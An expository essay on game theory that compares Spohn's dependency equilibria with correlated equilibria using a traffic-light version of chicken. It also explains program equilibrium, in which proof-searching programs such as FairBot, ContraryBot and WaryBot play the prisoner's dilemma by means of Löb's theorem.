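In the traditional game of matching pennies, where the players can't both win, one of Spohn's dependency equilibria has the coins always differ. The player who needs a match always loses, but he gets nothing whichever side he chooses, so neither side looks better to him. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes dependency equilibria as capturing "complete collaboration among players", which fits the prisoner's dilemma better than this game.

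Games like the prisoner's dilemma also have infinitely many dependency equilibria that are better for both players than the Nash equilibrium, as *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves. Spohn shows that any pair of acts that is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends a version of this result to games in which players are unsure about each other's type. The concept is therefore more useful for ruling out beliefs than for predicting which beliefs players will have.

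Spohn anticipates the objection that choices in separate rooms can't depend on each other without a causal loop. He answers that they may have a common cause. The later paper *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, gives the example of the two criminals in the original dilemma, whose beliefs have influenced each other over a long career of joint crimes. Such a history could also lead people to choose differently from each other. If one criminal has always driven the car while the other kept watch, they may take the same roles again without discussing it.

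### A traffic light

Players in chicken can exploit such a difference if both can see it. Suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get green. Both go straight on green and swerve on red. They always act differently, so each gets 4 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 2.5. Copies who both swerve get 2 each. If they use the same probability of swerving with independent random devices, they can average at most about 2.02 each.

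Each driver also does best to obey the light if the other does. A driver who sees red gets 1 by swerving and −10 by going straight. A driver who sees green gets 4 by going straight and 2 by swerving. This makes the arrangement a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In the usual story, a mediator picks a pair of acts at random and tells each player only her own act. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys.

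The probabilities that the light produces are not a dependency equilibrium. A driver who goes straight gets 4 and one who swerves gets 1, so by Spohn's test nobody should swerve. Spohn and colleagues explain that in a correlated equilibrium, no player could gain by breaking the dependence after she is told her part, while their own test compares acts within the dependence. But that comparison doesn't help a driver who has already seen a red light, because going straight would no longer be evidence that her light is green.

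Which kind of equilibrium gives players more depends on the game. With the payoffs above, no dependency equilibrium gives both drivers more than 2, because a driver who swerves never gets more than that. In the version Spohn analyses, two players who swerve get 6 each, a lone swerver gets 2 while the other player gets 7, and both get 0 if they crash. Both players swerving is better than only one swerving, which gives them an average of 4.5 each. If both players get the same amount, the most each can get is 6 in a dependency equilibrium, 5.25 in a correlated equilibrium and about 4.67 in a Nash equilibrium.

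Copies can still crash at a traffic light. Suppose you see red and think that your copy will obey its light if and only if you obey yours. If you go straight, you expect your copy to defy its green light and swerve, so going straight seems worth 4. Your copy sees green and reasons the same way, so obeying seems worth 4 to it and defying only 1. It therefore obeys its light while you defy yours, so you crash, and acting on the belief has again made it false.

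The copies can avoid this by choosing a policy before they see the light. Obeying the light is then worth 2.5, always swerving is worth 2, and always going straight is worth −10. Going straight on red and swerving on green is also worth 2.5, so the copies need a shared way to break the tie.

### Programs that look for proofs

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, considers programs that read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. The programs look for proofs about each other in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If each program simulated the other instead, the simulations would go on forever.

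This also solves the problem in the table at the start. Barasz and colleagues note that if programs respond to what their opponents *do*, several pairs of moves may satisfy the rules, or none may. They show that if the programs respond only to what can be *proved* in arithmetic, there is exactly one result. A program that finds no proof makes a default move, much like a predictor who writes 0 when she can't find a solution.

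Their simplest example, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though mutual defection might seem just as likely. By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then arithmetic can prove the statement. Suppose it were provable that both FairBots cooperate. Then each would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. Arithmetic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate.

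Suppose FairBot faces a reverser, which does the opposite of whatever FairBot does in their game. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the reverser cooperates.

1. Because the reverser does the opposite of FairBot, a proof that the reverser cooperates would show that FairBot defects.
2. But FairBot would find the proof and cooperate.
3. Arithmetic can verify that FairBot responds to the proof in this way, so it would also prove that FairBot cooperates.
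4. Arithmetic would then have proved a contradiction.

If arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof. FairBot therefore defects and the reverser cooperates, so FairBot gets $1,001,000 without having to recognise that its opponent is an anticopy.

"Opposite" has to mean the opposite of the other agent's move in this particular game. Another program might instead do the opposite of what FairBot would do against the same opponent. When this program plays FairBot, it defects, because FairBot would cooperate with FairBot. FairBot can't find a proof that the program cooperates, so it defects too. The two moves match because the program reversed the move FairBot would make against FairBot, not the move FairBot makes against the program. No program could do the opposite of every opponent's actual move, since against itself it would have to do the opposite of what it does.

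### Proofs about contrary programs

Suppose both programs are built to do the opposite of their opponent. ContraryBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise defects. (This program and the variants below are constructed examples.) When ContraryBot plays itself, a proof that it defects would make it cooperate, which leads to a contradiction by the same steps as before. So no such proof exists, and both ContraryBots defect.

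Both agents defect, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this if it is consistent. Proving it requires a stronger system, such as Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Barasz and colleagues point out the same gap in a simpler case. Peano arithmetic easily proves that a program written to defect always defects, but only the stronger system proves that Peano arithmetic has no proof that the program cooperates.

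The default move determines how ContraryBot plays against itself. WaryBot, which has the opposite default, defects when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates and otherwise cooperates. Two WaryBots both cooperate, because a proof that they cooperate would make them defect.

A ContraryBot and a WaryBot, however, reliably act differently. A proof that WaryBot defects would make ContraryBot cooperate, and a proof that ContraryBot cooperates would make WaryBot defect. Löb's theorem applies here as it does to two FairBots, so both statements are provable in arithmetic. Each program finds its proof, so ContraryBot cooperates and WaryBot defects.

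Two ContraryBots can also act differently if one of them searches for proofs in the stronger system. The weaker one cooperates only if it can prove that the stronger one defects. That would require proving that the stronger one never finds a certain proof, and if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the weaker one can't prove that anything is unprovable in the stronger system. So the weaker one defects. The stronger one can prove this because it has the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it cooperates.

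These programs can also play chicken if we replace cooperating with swerving and defecting with going straight. Each program then makes the best reply to any move it can prove its opponent will make.

| Programs | Moves | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ContraryBots | Both defect / go straight | $1,000 each | −10 each |
| Two WaryBots | Both cooperate / swerve | $1,000,000 each | 2 each |
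| ContraryBot and WaryBot | ContraryBot cooperates / swerves, WaryBot doesn't | $0 and $1,001,000 | 1 and 4 |
| Stronger and weaker ContraryBot | Stronger cooperates / swerves, weaker doesn't | $0 and $1,001,000 | 1 and 4 |

In the last row, the stronger program predicts its opponent correctly but gets the smaller payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, it does worse because cooperating is a bad reply to a defector. In chicken, swerving is the best reply to a driver who goes straight, but the driver who can't predict the other still gets the larger payoff, 4.
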